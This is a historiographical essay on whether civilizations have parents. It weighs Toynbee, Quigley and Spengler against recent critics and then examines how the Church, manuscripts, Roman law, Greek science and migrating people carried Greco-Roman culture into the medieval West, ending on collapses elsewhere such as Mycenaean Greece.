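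If civilizations are like crystals, they exist whether or not anybody counts them, only their edges are in doubt, and Toynbee can expect a true answer when he asks which of them have parents. But the bands of a rainbow are a convention of the people who look at it. If civilizations are like those bands, the answer depends on where Toynbee drew his lines, and a count such as fifteen out of twenty-one reflects his list more than the past. Melko's reply is an adequate defence of civilizations as a useful way of sorting societies. A theory about how often civilizations have descendants needs units that are more like crystals, and the disagreement over the lists gives little reason to think civilizations are.

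### New civilizations at the edges of old ones

Quigley believed that civilizations succeed one another, but he gave the church no special role. In his account, a civilization starts when two or more cultures mix, which happens mostly on their borders. Well inside a society, people eat, marry and worship as their neighbours do and hardly have to choose. On the border they meet more than one way of doing each thing, and a couple from different sides must decide how to bring up their children. Usually no new society forms, because that requires people's choices to fit together and enough families in one place to make similar ones.

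Quigley wrote that the new society also needs an "instrument of expansion" to become a civilization. Some people must have a reason to invent things, and some must control more wealth than they need and use the surplus to put the inventions into practice. He imagined a hundred people who produce a hundred meals a day. If everyone eats one meal, nobody has time to try anything new. But if twenty-five people get two meals each, twenty-five get one, and fifty get half a meal, the richest twenty-five can each give up half a meal. They can give these 12.5 meals to twenty-five of the hungriest in return for building a better way of producing food.

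Many kinds of organisation can collect such a surplus. Quigley thought slavery did so in the Greco-Roman world and feudalism in the early West. Decline starts when the people who control the surplus stop investing it and spend it on display and protecting their position. A long period of class conflict and war follows and ends in a single empire, which outsiders eventually invade. Meanwhile, peoples mix on the edges of the society. Western civilization, in his account, grew up mainly in France because France was on the edge of the Greco-Roman world.

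This account covers cases that Toynbee's theory of churches does not. Greece can descend from Crete even if there was no lost Cretan religion, because Greek civilization began on the shores of the Aegean, on the edge of the Cretan one. Quigley's table of sixteen civilizations also includes two relations that are easy to confuse. Ten of the sixteen had a predecessor. Four of these, the Cretan, Hittite, Canaanite and Japanese, were offshoots that began while the older civilization still existed, so no collapse produced them. The other six, the Greco-Roman, Hindu, Chinese, Western, Orthodox and Islamic, began at about the time their predecessors ended.

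Quigley's dates leave little or no room for an interregnum. In four of these six cases, the new civilization begins in the same year, or the same rounded year, in which the old one ends. He counted the centuries of mixture and slow preparation as part of the new society's life, so the West starts in 500 in his table but does not expand until about 970. Toynbee placed the first part of this period, up to about 675, in a gap between two civilizations. The two historians did not disagree about events, so the length of the gap depends partly on when one starts to call a society new.

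A serious weakness of Quigley's explanation is that it depends mostly on the instrument of expansion, which he usually identified after the fact. He wrote that cultures mix in millions of cases and that only about two dozen civilizations have ever resulted, so mixture alone explains very little. By his own account, the West remained one civilization while replacing its instrument twice, first when commercial capitalism took over from feudalism and then when industrial capitalism took over from state-controlled trade. He could therefore have treated feudalism as a reform of the Greco-Roman economy, and the medieval West as a later stage of the same civilization. He would have answered that invasion and mixture make the difference, but Rome had also mixed with its neighbours for centuries without becoming a different civilization.

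The three historians divide the same past in quite different ways:

| | Toynbee's early list | Quigley | Wilkinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to draw the line | The smallest society whose history makes sense on its own | More dealings inside than outside, and an instrument of expansion | Cities joined by war and politics |
| Number of civilizations | 21 | 16 named, perhaps 24 in all | 14 |
| Greece and Rome, then the medieval West | Parent and child, joined by the Church | Old civilization, then a new one on its edge | Two phases of one civilization |
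| Ancient and later China | Two civilizations | Two civilizations | One civilization |
| Islam | Descended from ancient Syria | Descended from the Greco-Roman world | Part of Central civilization |

### "The West" as a family tree

More recent critics have concentrated on the claim that the West descends from Greece and Rome. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah attacked it in his 2016 Reith Lectures for the BBC. He pointed out that Muslim scholars inherited the same Greek books, and that Latin readers in the Middle Ages recovered a good deal of Aristotle through Arabic. The usual story leaves this out and has the Greeks hand a golden nugget to the Romans, who pass it to western Europe. Appiah blamed an old idea of culture as an organic whole, expressed in the anthropologist E. B. Tylor's 1871 definition of culture as "that complex whole". Appiah thinks culture is a loose collection of things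 that people take up and drop, so nobody has a claim to Plato by birth.

In *The West* (2023), the archaeologist Naoise Mac Sweeney retold the history of the West through fourteen lives, several of them of people who claimed a different ancestry from the one in the textbooks. The philosopher al-Kindi, who worked in Baghdad in the ninth century, is said to have made the forefather of the Greeks a brother of the forefather of the Arabs, which made Greek learning part of the Arabs' own inheritance. In the twelfth century Godfrey of Viterbo, who served the German emperors, traced their line back to Troy. Both men chose ancestors who would please the people they served.

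Josephine Quinn, a historian of the ancient world, made the most general case in *How the World Made the West* (2024). She traced four thousand years of contact, beginning with the sailors and traders of the Bronze Age Levant, and argued that connections between people, not civilizations, cause historical change. In her view, the Greeks and Romans knew how much they owed to older neighbours, and the idea of separate civilizations is a modern one that historians have read back into the past. Kumar's history of the word fits this view, since French writers coined "civilization" in the mid-eighteenth century and the plural came into use only between about 1780 and 1830.

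Civilizations could have existed before there was a word for them, just as prices rose and fell before anybody spoke of inflation. Quinn's evidence rules out a single pure line of descent for the West, but the West could still have inherited from many sources, and much more from some than from others. French, Spanish and Italian, for example, come from Latin in a way that they do not come from Phoenician. Describing connections also requires saying what they connect, whether cities, peoples, religions or something larger.

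Toynbee is also closer to these critics than he may seem. Hall shows that in 1948 he wrote that the descendants of his Western readers would be heirs of Confucius as well as Socrates, because anyone could now study the thought of every civilization. By 1961 he had given the West two parent civilizations. The older picture of Western history as one long tradition beginning in the ancient world still has defenders, including James Hankins and Allen Guelzo in their textbook *The Golden Thread* (2025). Someone who takes this view can accept most of what Quinn says about borrowing and still hold that a tradition exists wherever people keep reading and answering the same books. But if reading and answering the books is what makes the tradition, readers in Baghdad belonged to it too.

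### A scale larger than the nation

Kumar defends civilization as a scale of study that shows things national histories miss, but he does not try to save Toynbee's laws. He thinks the parts of the *Study* may be better than the whole. One of his examples is Scotland. Under pressure from the Scandinavians, its kings took over the northern lands of the Anglo-Saxon kingdom of Northumbria, made Edinburgh their capital, and ruled in English. This helps explain why the union with England centuries later caused relatively little disruption.

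The Ottoman Empire is another example. It had expanded mostly towards Europe until a Shiite revolution in Iran in the early sixteenth century. To keep the revolution from spreading, the Ottomans turned to the Arab lands and conquered Syria and Egypt. The empire, which had also seen itself as the heir of Rome and Byzantium, became more strictly Islamic. A historian who studied only Turkey could easily miss that the cause lay in Iran.

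Both examples support looking beyond the nation, but both can be explained without assuming that civilizations are born, die or have parents. The Ottoman case is a story of contact, and McNeill could have told it equally well.

Kumar goes further and defends one of Toynbee's boldest claims, that the Abbasid Caliphate resumed the Persian Empire after a break of more than a thousand years. Toynbee withdrew the idea of a "conscious continuity" in 1961, but Kumar wonders whether Toynbee gave in too quickly and cites two historians who traced long continuities. Fernand Braudel traced North Africa's hostility towards the West in the Algerian war, which ended in 1962, back to the Phoenicians' founding of Carthage almost three thousand years earlier. Patricia Crone traced the beliefs of the Khurramis, Iranian villagers who resisted Islam, back to third-century Zoroastrianism and found versions of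 those beliefs surviving close to our own time.

Crone's claim is the strongest of the three. She could point to particular villages in the mountains of Iran where parents could teach their children the old beliefs, so there is a plausible way for the beliefs to have lasted. Braudel's claim covers a whole region that was in turn Roman, Christian and Muslim, and he named nothing that could have kept one attitude alive through those changes. Toynbee had only the resemblance between the two empires, and the same rivers, deserts and trade routes could have led two conquerors to similar borders without the later one knowing about the earlier.

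### Asking what crossed the collapse

Crone's case is convincing because it identifies a carrier, and historians can look for carriers without first settling whether civilizations exist. They can ask what people in Gaul knew, owned and could do in 400, how much of it people there still had in 800, and how it had reached them, rather than whether the medieval West was Rome's child.

In his 1956 review of Toynbee, Lewis Mumford thought that a method that searched for continuities would find many links Toynbee had missed. Language, fire, tools and moral rules all predate the first civilization, and every later society has built on them. Toynbee had described the self-governing towns of medieval Europe as a revival of the Greek city-state because he had no good way to describe ordinary exchange and gradual growth.

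People on most sides of the dispute could accept the question in this form. Sorokin could trace religion, law and technology separately and date each one on its own. Collingwood could call the result a transformation, and Wilkinson could call it a change within one region of a larger system. In Quigley's account, families on a border carry customs over and decide which ones to keep.

The word "inheritance" also covers several different cases. Some things pass continuously from one generation to the next, as spoken Latin did while it turned into French. Others fall out of use and return, as Justinian's Digest did when scholars in Italy began studying it again after centuries. Others return through a third society, as some of Aristotle did through Arabic. A craft usually needs a living teacher in every generation, so a gap of forty years may end it, whereas a book can go unread for centuries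 as long as somebody keeps a copy.

Listing carriers has drawbacks. Historians cannot tell from a list how many carriers make a society an heir, and there is probably no number that would. Succession becomes a matter of degree, and two historians with the same list may still disagree about which items are important. Carriers also depend on one another. The Church brought Latin, books, schools and a body of law into the new kingdoms, and each survived partly because the others did. Counting them one by one misses this connection, which Toynbee was right about in the case of the Church, even if he was wrong about civilizations.

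Claims of descent need separate treatment, because people can claim an ancestor from whom they received almost nothing, as Godfrey did with the Trojans. But such claims still have effects. Scholars at Charlemagne's court regarded Rome's books as theirs and copied them in large numbers, and many Latin works survive only because of those copies.

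## What passed from the Greco-Roman world to the medieval West

Toynbee's theory depends on Rome more than on any other case, because he drew his signs of affiliation from it. For each carrier of Greco-Roman culture, we can ask whether it survived the collapse without a break, was revived after long neglect, or arrived through a third society. Toynbee's theory requires that much of this culture came through the Church without a break and with its meaning largely intact. Spengler claimed that the meaning changed regardless of the route.

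### How deep the break was

A theory of succession has less to explain if little collapsed in the fifth century. In *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971), the historian Peter Brown treated the centuries from about AD 150 to 750 as an inventive period rather than the decay of a better one. He wrote mostly about religion, art and ideas, and much of his evidence came from the eastern provinces. Some historians took a similar view of politics. Walter Goffart, quoted by Garrick-Mason in *The Spectator*, remarked in 1980 that the fall of the Western Empire was "an imaginative experiment that got a little out of hand".

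Bryan Ward-Perkins, an Oxford archaeologist, replied in a 2005 book that this view does not fit the physical evidence. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Ages were Dark* (2006), he described "a startling decline in western standards of living" between the fifth and seventh centuries, which affected peasants and kings alike. Much of his evidence comes from everyday objects. Monte Testaccio, a hill in Rome, consists of broken jars, and *Resource Depletion III*, which summarises his argument, puts their number at 53 million. Under the Empire, good tableware was common even in remote villas. BookPage's review reports that in the post-Roman West, tiled roofs and good tableware disappeared and people almost stopped using coins in daily life.

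In *The Fall of Rome*, a dialogue on their publisher's website, Ward-Perkins and Heather (2005) agreed that Rome's fall had huge effects. Ward-Perkins wrote of a return to "prehistoric" levels of comfort. Heather stressed the effect on landowners, who had made their careers in an empire-wide system of patronage and now had to serve local kings.

Ward-Perkins and Brown contradict each other less than it seems, because they studied different things in different places. A society can stop making roof tiles while its theologians do original work. The two historians do disagree about whether one may call such a change a decline. Ward-Perkins thought that treating every change as a neutral "transformation" hides the fact that things have sometimes gone terribly wrong. The archaeology supports him on the narrower question of material living standards.

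Chris Wickham, in *Framing the Early Middle Ages* (2005), compared regions from Denmark to Egypt and found that they changed in different ways. He gave most weight to the Roman land tax, which had paid the army and moved grain and oil across the Mediterranean. Western kings gradually came to support their soldiers with land instead, and long-distance exchange shrank. How much trade and production survived in each region depended largely on how rich the local landowners were. Britain lost nearly all of it, while northern Gaul, where Frankish nobles were wealthy, kept large potteries. Egypt went on paying taxes and making goods in bulk.

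Several measurements help show the size and timing of the fall. One is lead pollution, since lead ore usually contains silver and smelting it for silver released lead into the air. *The potential of gypsum speleothems for paleoclimatology* lists ice from Greenland, the Russian Arctic and the Alps among the places where lead from Roman mines in Spain settled. Joseph McConnell and colleagues dated the Greenland lead closely in 2018. *Resilience and livestock adaptations to demographic growth and technological change* compares cattle bones from north-east Spain over about a thousand years. Historians' population figures for the city of Rome are rough estimates, based partly on the food that the state handed out there.

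| Measure | High point | Later | When the fall began |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the city of Rome | About 1 million under the early emperors | Perhaps 500,000 around 400; well under 100,000 by the late sixth century | Steepest in the fifth and sixth centuries |
| Lead in Greenland ice | First and second centuries AD | Low for more than five hundred years | The plague of the 160s |
| Cattle size in north-east Spain | Early Empire | Smaller in the late Roman and post-Roman periods | Late Roman period |
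| Good pottery in Britain | Widely available under the Empire | Nearly all crude and local | Early fifth century, within about two generations |

None of these changes began in 476. Lead fell three centuries earlier, when the Empire was still strong, and cattle in Spain also first became smaller under Roman rule. Toynbee and Spengler also thought that the decline came long before the barbarians, but they put it before the emperors, under whom the economy peaked. In a separate Spanish record, *Quantitative assessment of Pb sources in isotopic mixtures* attributes about 90 per cent of the lead between 100 BC and AD 150 to metalworking, compared with about 60 per cent at the start of the period.

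Each series also has its own weakness. Lead pollution varied widely between regions, as the title of *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* indicates, so one place can't represent all of Europe. Lead also measures mining, not comfort. Small cattle may have suited a family farm better than large ones. *Pre-Roman improvements to agricultural production* reports that livestock in western Europe got smaller from the Neolithic until the Romans reversed the trend, so the later shrinkage may be a return to older farming habits. In one of the Spanish zones, the decrease after the late Roman period is not statistically significant.

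The break was therefore deep in the western economy, but it varied between regions and took several centuries. Crafts that depended on large markets could not continue once those markets shrank. Whatever passed to the medieval West needed another source of support.

### The Church

By 400 most cities in the western provinces had a bishop, whose territory usually matched the city's own. In much of Gaul, medieval dioceses kept the outlines of these Roman territories. As imperial offices disappeared, men who would once have held them became bishops. Sidonius Apollinaris, a Gallic landowner whose father-in-law had briefly been emperor, became bishop of Clermont in about 470 and helped to defend the city against the Visigoths. A century later Gregory, bishop of Tours, wrote that all but five of his predecessors had been his relatives.

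Monasteries gave the Church a base outside the cities. Benedict wrote his rule in Italy in the first half of the sixth century. It set aside hours for reading every day, so monasteries that followed it needed books. Cassiodorus, a retired minister of the Ostrogothic kings, founded a monastery in southern Italy and wrote a guide to reading and copying for its monks. The Irish monk Columbanus founded monasteries at Luxeuil in Gaul in about 590 and at Bobbio in northern Italy in 614.

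In Italy and most of Gaul and Spain, the Church survived the collapse without interruption, as Toynbee said. The exception is lowland Britain, where organised Christianity had largely disappeared by the time missionaries arrived from Rome in 597. The English therefore converted to a religion that many of their neighbours had inherited.

It is harder to say whether the Church remained the same institution. Heather argued that the Church of the late Empire had built its lines of authority around the Roman state, and that even those that survived the state's fall changed fundamentally. Emperors had summoned the general councils, beginning with Nicaea in 325, and had banished bishops who defied them. Heather thought the medieval papacy, with the pope as a kind of monarch, would have been "inconceivable" if powerful western emperors had survived. If Heather is right, the Church that helped to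 form the West was partly a product of the Empire's collapse.

Beliefs changed less than government. Clergy at Charlemagne's court professed nearly the same creed as the Greek-speaking bishops of the fourth century. The best-known difference is the Latin word *filioque*, which churches in Spain and later in Francia added to say that the Holy Spirit comes from the Son as well as the Father. The Greek Church rejected the addition, and it became one of the disputes behind the break of 1054. A quarrel over one word suggests that both sides read the rest of the creed in much the same way, which is hard to reconcile with Spengler's denial of inheritance.

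The Church also passed on Latin but changed its use. Heather pointed out that under the Empire a young man learned a particular kind of Latin because it led to a post in the bureaucracy. When those posts disappeared, so did the schooling that depended on them. Ward-Perkins compared Pompeii, with its painted signs and graffiti, to the settlements that came after the Empire, none of which revolved around writing for many centuries. Clergy still needed Latin for the Bible and the services, so it survived as the language of a profession while ordinary speech drifted away from it. In 813 a council at Tours told priests to put their sermons into the "rustic Roman" tongue or into German so that people could understand them. Scholars around Charlemagne were restoring ancient spelling and grammar at the time, which widened the gap between written Latin and everyday speech.

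### Books

Estimates of how much ancient literature survives range from about 1 to 10 per cent. According to Tales of Times Forgotten's *Are There More Surviving Ancient Writings in Greek or Latin* (2021), scholars usually guess that about 1 per cent of the known Greek and Latin works survive. Carrier, who blames Christians for the loss, calculates 2 per cent or less. The Music Salon (2020) estimates about 5 per cent, since the surviving pagan works would fill little more than a thousand scrolls and the largest ordinary libraries held about 20,000. History for Atheists' *The Lost Books of Photios' Bibliotheca* (2017) puts the usual guess at about 10 per cent.

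All four figures come from blogs, and they measure different things. One writer calculates the loss as a share of the works whose titles we know, another as a share of a library's contents. All four imply that at least nine-tenths is lost.

The Music Salon also reports that nothing survives from 276 of the 772 classical Latin authors known by name, or 36 per cent. This is much lower than the other estimates of loss, but it counts an author as surviving if even one line remains. Livy counts as surviving, although only 35 of the 142 books of his history of Rome survive whole.

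History of Information's *Approximately 1880 Manuscript Codices or Fragments Survive of Texts Written before 800* draws on the catalogue of E. A. Lowe, who dated Latin books and fragments, mostly by their handwriting. It lists 113 from the fifth century, 157 from the sixth, 198 from the seventh and 834 from the eighth. Only 264 date from between 550 and 750, so most of the eighth-century books were made after 750, shortly before or during Charlemagne's reign. For the ninth century, Bernhard Bischoff's catalogue lists more than seven thousand manuscripts from the Continent.

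The increase between the seventh and eighth centuries is about fourfold, or 1.4 per cent a year. *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009) estimates that western European book production grew by an average of about 1 per cent a year from the sixth century to the eighteenth, and finds that monasteries mattered most in the early period. Some of the eighth-century increase must reflect survival instead of production, because a book in a well-kept monastery library was far more likely to survive than one in a fifth-century town house. Even common books can have tiny survival rates. *Classics in Education, c. 800–1200* (Tahkokallio, 2016) cites an estimate that England had 40,000 missals, the priest's book for the Mass, in about 1400. Around 90 remain, or one in 440, largely because the Reformation made them unlawful.

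Even so, the jump in the number of manuscripts around 800 is too large to be explained by how books happened to be stored. For many Latin authors, the oldest manuscript we have is from the ninth century. The copyists worked from older books that had lain in Italy and elsewhere, often unread. The texts therefore survived the collapse as physical books, while the practice of reading them lapsed and later revived. Some works found few readers until another revival. The two best manuscripts of Lucretius are from the ninth century, but hardly anybody read him until the Italian book-hunter Poggio Bracciolini found a copy in 1417.

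Copyists also destroyed books. In the seventh century, monks at Bobbio scraped the ink off a fine old copy of Cicero's *Republic* to reuse the parchment for Augustine's commentary on the Psalms, which they thought more useful. Scholars knew most of Cicero's work only through quotations until 1819, when Angelo Mai read the traces under the Augustine. The Vatican now holds the manuscript.

Whether a classical text survived probably depended more often on its usefulness to schools than on hostility to it. Brewminate's *Classics Lost and Found* argues that works on the curriculum were copied while difficult or unsuitable ones were not, which would also explain why so many grammars survive. Boys probably learned to read from the Psalter and simple moral sayings, as Tahkokallio describes, and only those with higher ambitions went on to a secondary stage of Latin.

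Whether a text kept its original meaning depended on the kind of book. Medieval pupils learned the same eight parts of speech from the grammar of Donatus, a fourth-century Roman schoolmaster, as his own pupils had. But Christian readers came to interpret Virgil's fourth *Eclogue*, which celebrates the birth of a child who will bring back a golden age, as a prophecy of Christ. Spengler would have recognised the reading of Virgil as the kind of misunderstanding he described, but he had no good explanation for the continuity in grammar.

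### Roman law

Roman law reached the medieval West by two routes. One was the continuous use, in some places, of a simplified version. In 506 Alaric II, the Visigothic king of southern Gaul and Spain, issued a digest of imperial laws and jurists' writings for his Roman subjects, and courts in Gaul used it for centuries after the Franks had driven his people out. The Church as a body also claimed to live by Roman law. The law that survived this way was much cruder than that of classical jurists such as Papinian.

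The other route was Justinian's Digest, the fullest statement of Roman law, most of whose text had been written in Italy. By the emperor's own count, his commissioners reduced nearly two thousand books and three million lines to about 150,000 lines. He extended his laws to Italy in 554, after reconquering it. Pope Gregory I quoted the Digest in a letter of 603. The next known use in the West came 473 years later, in a lawsuit at Marturi in Tuscany in 1076, where the court relied on a passage from it to restore property to a monastery.

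The sixth-century copy of the Digest that had survived in Italy belonged to the city of Pisa until the Florentines carried it off in 1406. Most scholars trace the medieval texts back to it. Irnerius was teaching the Digest at Bologna by the early twelfth century, and teachers there explained it word by word in notes around the text. In the first half of the thirteenth century, Accursius collected nearly 97,000 of these notes into a standard commentary. This is the clearest case of recovery by study, and the Church did not lead it, since the leading teachers of civil law were laymen.

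The glossators, as these teachers are called, greatly changed some meanings. Justinian's Code contains a rule that when a child has several guardians, all must agree before their joint guardianship can end. Medieval lawyers turned it into a maxim, "what touches all must be approved by all", and Edward I of England used it in 1295 when he summoned the clergy to a parliament to ask for money. A rule of family law had become a principle of consent to taxation. This change is a strong example for Spengler's argument, but without the Code, Edward's clerks would have had no such maxim to quote.

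Many other rules kept their original meaning. A Roman who sold a slave or an ox with a hidden defect had to take back the purchase or refund part of the price. The glossators understood this rule as the Romans had, and buyers in much of Europe can still make a similar claim. Private bargains had changed less than politics, so the rules governing them needed less reinterpretation.

Byzantium complicates this picture of inheritance because the West recovered Roman law from a book, the Digest, that the eastern Romans had made and never stopped using. Officials in Constantinople compiled it in Latin, and later emperors continued to apply it. Around 900, their lawyers completed a rearranged Greek version, the *Basilika*.

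### Greek science and philosophy

Few people in the early medieval West could read Greek. Boethius, a Roman senator who served the Ostrogothic king Theodoric, planned to translate all of Plato and Aristotle into Latin, but the king had him executed in about 524. For about six hundred years, western scholars knew Aristotle chiefly through two short works on logic that Boethius had translated. They had little more of Plato than part of the *Timaeus*.

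The Greek originals survived because scribes in Constantinople went on copying them. Most Greek works we can read today come from Byzantine manuscripts of the ninth century or later. Nobody there had to rediscover Aristotle, although the number of people who studied him rose and fell.

Wealthy patrons in Baghdad, which the Abbasid caliphs founded in 762, paid for translations of Greek works for more than two centuries. Many translators were Christians whose churches used Syriac, a form of Aramaic, and had already translated Greek works on medicine and logic into it. The most famous, Hunayn ibn Ishaq (died 873), listed 129 works by the physician Galen and who had translated each. He searched Mesopotamia, Syria, Palestine and Egypt for Galen's book on scientific proof, and found about half of it in Damascus. People in the Islamic world thus searched for and recovered Greek learning some three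 centuries before Latin scholars did.

Toledo, in central Spain, was under Muslim rule until a Christian king took it in 1085. It had Arabic books and people who spoke both Arabic and the local Romance language. Gerard of Cremona came from Italy to read Ptolemy's great work on astronomy, which he could not find in Latin. He finished translating it in about 1175, and his pupils listed some seventy works he had put into Latin. Jewish scholars also took part. One translated Avicenna's treatise on the soul aloud into Romance while a churchman, Dominicus Gundissalinus, wrote it down in Latin.

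Other translators worked directly from Greek. James of Venice translated several works of Aristotle before 1150, and William of Moerbeke translated nearly all of them in the following century. In Sicily, an unknown translator rendered Ptolemy from a Greek manuscript that a royal envoy had brought from Constantinople, about fifteen years before Gerard finished his version. Readers preferred Gerard's, and we still call the book by its Arabic name, the *Almagest*. The West relied on Arabic texts most in astronomy and medicine, less for Aristotle and very little for Plato.

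Before these books reached the Latin West, Arabic scholars had corrected Ptolemy's figures, written commentaries on Aristotle and made algebra a separate subject. Ibn al-Haytham had argued, against Euclid and Ptolemy, that we see because light enters the eye, not because rays leave it. Latin students of optics around 1250 therefore learned things that nobody in antiquity had known.

In 1277 the bishop of Paris, Étienne Tempier, condemned 219 propositions that he believed teachers in the university were discussing. Several stated that the world had no beginning. Aristotle had argued this, and Averroes, a judge and philosopher in Muslim Spain, had defended it in his commentaries. The idea alarmed Tempier because it had reached Paris intact and contradicted Genesis. This gives good reason to doubt Spengler's claim that the "three Aristotles" shared no thoughts. Thomas Aquinas, who had died three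 years earlier, had accepted much of Aristotle's philosophy but denied that Aristotle had proved the world had no beginning.

Christian theologians used Aristotle in ways he would have found strange, such as to explain how bread becomes the body of Christ. Spengler is right that they used him for their own purposes, but wrong that they misunderstood him.

### People

Until recently, historians had to judge the scale of the barbarian migrations from hostile Roman writers and grave goods. DNA from skeletons now offers a check on this evidence. The newest large study, *Demography and life histories across the Roman frontier in Germany 400–700 ce* (Blöcher, Vallini and colleagues, 2026), adds 258 ancient genomes, most from cemeteries in southern Germany. Strontium in the bones, which varies with the local rock, also helped to show who had grown up elsewhere.

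The best evidence comes from Altheim in Bavaria. Between about 400 and 470, a small group with ancestry like that of northern Europeans lived there. Some were probably descendants of soldiers or farm workers whom Rome had settled near the frontier. From about 470, when Roman government in the area collapsed, people arrived whose ancestors, like those of many people at a nearby Roman fort, came largely from the Balkans and Italy. They married into the northern families at once. By the early seventh century, the population's mix of ancestry resembled that of modern central Europeans.

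At Altheim, the newcomers after 470 were mostly people from Roman towns and forts who moved a short distance into the countryside, which is close to the reverse of the traditional story. About 35 per cent of the people living there around 470 had grown up elsewhere, but only about 7 per cent had by 540. Blöcher and colleagues concluded that individuals and small groups of relatives had moved, not whole peoples. They found probable second cousins in cemeteries 270 kilometres apart.

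People carried their family customs from the Roman world into the medieval West. From the family trees, Blöcher and colleagues identified 68 probable couples who had children only with each other, and five people who had children with more than one partner. They found no marriages between close relatives. They also found no widows who had married their husband's brother, as was the practice in Avar communities in Hungary at the time. Most couples lived near the husband's family, but a family line could continue through a daughter, as late Roman inheritance law allowed.

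Blöcher and colleagues interpret these customs as a continuation of late Roman practice that Christianity had reinforced. The continuity is plausible, but the Church's role is uncertain because Romans avoided marrying close relatives before they were Christian, as did some communities in Iron Age Britain. The people of Altheim's region came to speak a form of German despite their partly Roman ancestry. Their genes, speech and marriage customs came from different sources, which is consistent with Sorokin's view that a culture is not a single system.

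Southern Germany was not typical of all of Europe. *Ancient DNA connects large-scale migration with the spread of Slavs* (Gretzinger, Biermann and colleagues, 2025) analyses DNA from 555 people, 359 of them from Slavic settlements. It estimates that migrants from eastern Europe replaced more than 80 per cent of the local gene pool in eastern Germany, Poland and Croatia between the sixth and eighth centuries. Croatia had been Roman territory for centuries, and the Croats later joined the Latin Church and used Latin in law and government for about a thousand years. So a population with few Roman ancestors could belong to the medieval West as fully as the Bavarians, which supports Toynbee's view that the newcomers became heirs by conversion rather than by descent.

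Evidence for other regions is still slight. *Reconstructing the genetic ancestry of the archaeological site in Amiternum* reports a sharp break in central Italy between Roman and early medieval burials, but only one of the 16 people sampled dates from the Roman period. *The genetic history of Portugal over the past 5,000 years* includes four early medieval people, one of whom has clear genetic links to central Europe. Both samples are too small to show how many migrants came.

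### One parent, one church, one child

Toynbee's idea that one church linked the two civilizations fits the years from about 500 to 800 well, when the clergy kept Latin in use, made most of the books, and sent missions that brought peoples who had never been Roman into the Church. It fits much less well after about 1050, when lay professors revived the study of the Digest, and Muslims and Jews had a large part in bringing Greek science to Latin readers. A defender of Toynbee can fairly answer that the West already existed by then and was adding to its inheritance. But on that defense, the Church explains how the West began and leaves unexplained how it acquired much of what people now call its classical heritage.

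The claim that the West had a single parent civilization was always weak, as Toynbee admitted when he added the Syriac civilization in 1961. The Hebrew Bible came from outside the Greco-Roman world, and it influenced early medieval government in practical ways. Bishops anointed Charlemagne's father, Pippin, as king in 751, and writers compared such kings to David. In 779 Charlemagne ordered everyone to pay the tithe, a tenth of their produce, which the clergy justified by the law of Moses. No Roman emperor had been anointed or had ordered everyone to pay a tithe. Christians had greatly changed the meaning of the Hebrew scriptures, since they read them as a prophecy of Christ and no longer kept most of their laws. Jewish communities across Europe still read them in Hebrew and kept the laws, which makes them the more direct heirs.

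The West was not the only heir to the Greco-Roman world. On Collingwood's view of change, Byzantium looks more like the same civilization, diminished, than like a second successor. In a Greek dialogue from 634, quoted at the start of the online review *The Fall of Rome, and the End of Civilization*, a speaker asks whether "Romania", the Roman Empire, still stands as it did at the beginning or has shrunk. People who could ask this believed they lived in the same state.

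The early caliphs took over a working Roman tax administration, which the Frankish kings had largely lost. Officials in Damascus kept its registers in Greek until about 700, and the first Islamic gold coins imitated those of the Byzantine emperors. Scholars in Baghdad acquired Greek philosophy and medicine long before those in Paris did. The Islamic world of 850 was a better heir of Rome than the Frankish kingdom, judged by its use of Greek science or the continuity of its government. But of the two, only the Franks had a Roman emperor of their own, a Latin Church and an ambition to revive Rome.

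Neither Toynbee nor Spengler is right about whether the inheritance as a whole kept its meaning. Grammar, astronomy and the rules of sale reached the West with their sense largely unchanged, even after long gaps or through several languages, because pupils could check them against actual sentences, eclipses and sales. Institutions and symbols, such as the papacy, the imperial title and Virgil's prophecy, changed far more, even some that had never gone out of use. Toynbee's Church, which had the most continuous route, altered its own government more than Gerard of Cremona altered Ptolemy in translating him, so an unbroken route did not guarantee an unchanged meaning.

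## What followed other collapses

The medieval West received its Roman inheritance through a church, monastery libraries, an eastern empire that had not fallen and a neighbouring civilization whose scholars read Greek. Few other collapsed societies have had their culture passed on in so many ways, so Rome may be a poor guide to other collapses. Archaeologists have compared recoveries in several parts of the world, usually without asking whether one civilization descends from another. Their cases test Toynbee's theory better than Rome does, because he drew the theory from Rome.

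### Templates and rumours

*After Collapse* (2006), edited by Glenn Schwartz and John Nichols, contains eleven case studies on places from Syria to the Andes. Its subject is "regeneration", the return of a complex society after a collapse. According to a review by the Pioneer America Society, Schwartz defined a complex society as one with a large population, states, towns and usually social classes. His definition leaves out religion, language and art, so a region can regenerate without inheriting anything. In another review, Rosen argued that states often form under the influence of older ones, and that regeneration is a special case in which there is some cultural continuity with the society that collapsed.

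Bennet Bronson, one of the contributors, described two ways people rebuild. In "template regeneration", rulers copy an earlier state they know in detail from written records. In "stimulus regeneration", they know little more than that a great state once existed there, or they claim that one did. They use this memory to make central rule acceptable, but take their institutions from elsewhere, perhaps from their enemies. Bronson thought the memory might be no more than "an unsubstantiated rumor".

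Founders claim an older state as an ancestor whether they built from its template or only from rumours of it. A state built from a template would have looked different without the older one, whereas a state built on a rumour might have looked much the same. Charlemagne's empire falls somewhere between. His scholars had real Roman books, but the counts and sworn followers he governed through were mostly Frankish.

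Founders also need people who know how to govern. Kenny Sims studied a valley in southern Peru after the Wari empire collapsed around AD 1000. He argued that Wari officials had given local leaders little chance to learn administration, so they could not set up a new hierarchy. Sims also thought that a collapse does most damage in places the state had ruled directly. Alan Kolata, in the same volume, argued that direct rule changes how subject peoples see their own past, which the reviewer took to mean that they could more easily follow the old state's template later. Both may be right, because close control can leave a clearer model of government but also more people who cannot manage without the state.

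### Greece: the same gods before and after

Greek-speaking rulers governed Mycenae, Pylos and other centres in southern Greece from about 1400 to 1200 BC. Their clerks kept accounts on clay tablets in Linear B, a script with a sign for each syllable. Around 1200 BC most of the palaces burned within a few decades. Nobody restored the palace system, and writing stopped on the mainland. The number of known settlements fell by well over half in the next two centuries. By the eighth century BC Greeks were writing again, with an alphabet they had adapted from the Phoenicians.

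In 1952 the English architect Michael Ventris worked out the sounds of the Linear B signs and found that the language was Greek. He had expected something closer to Etruscan. The tablets list rations, livestock, chariot wheels and offerings to gods including Zeus, Hera, Poseidon, Hermes and Dionysus.

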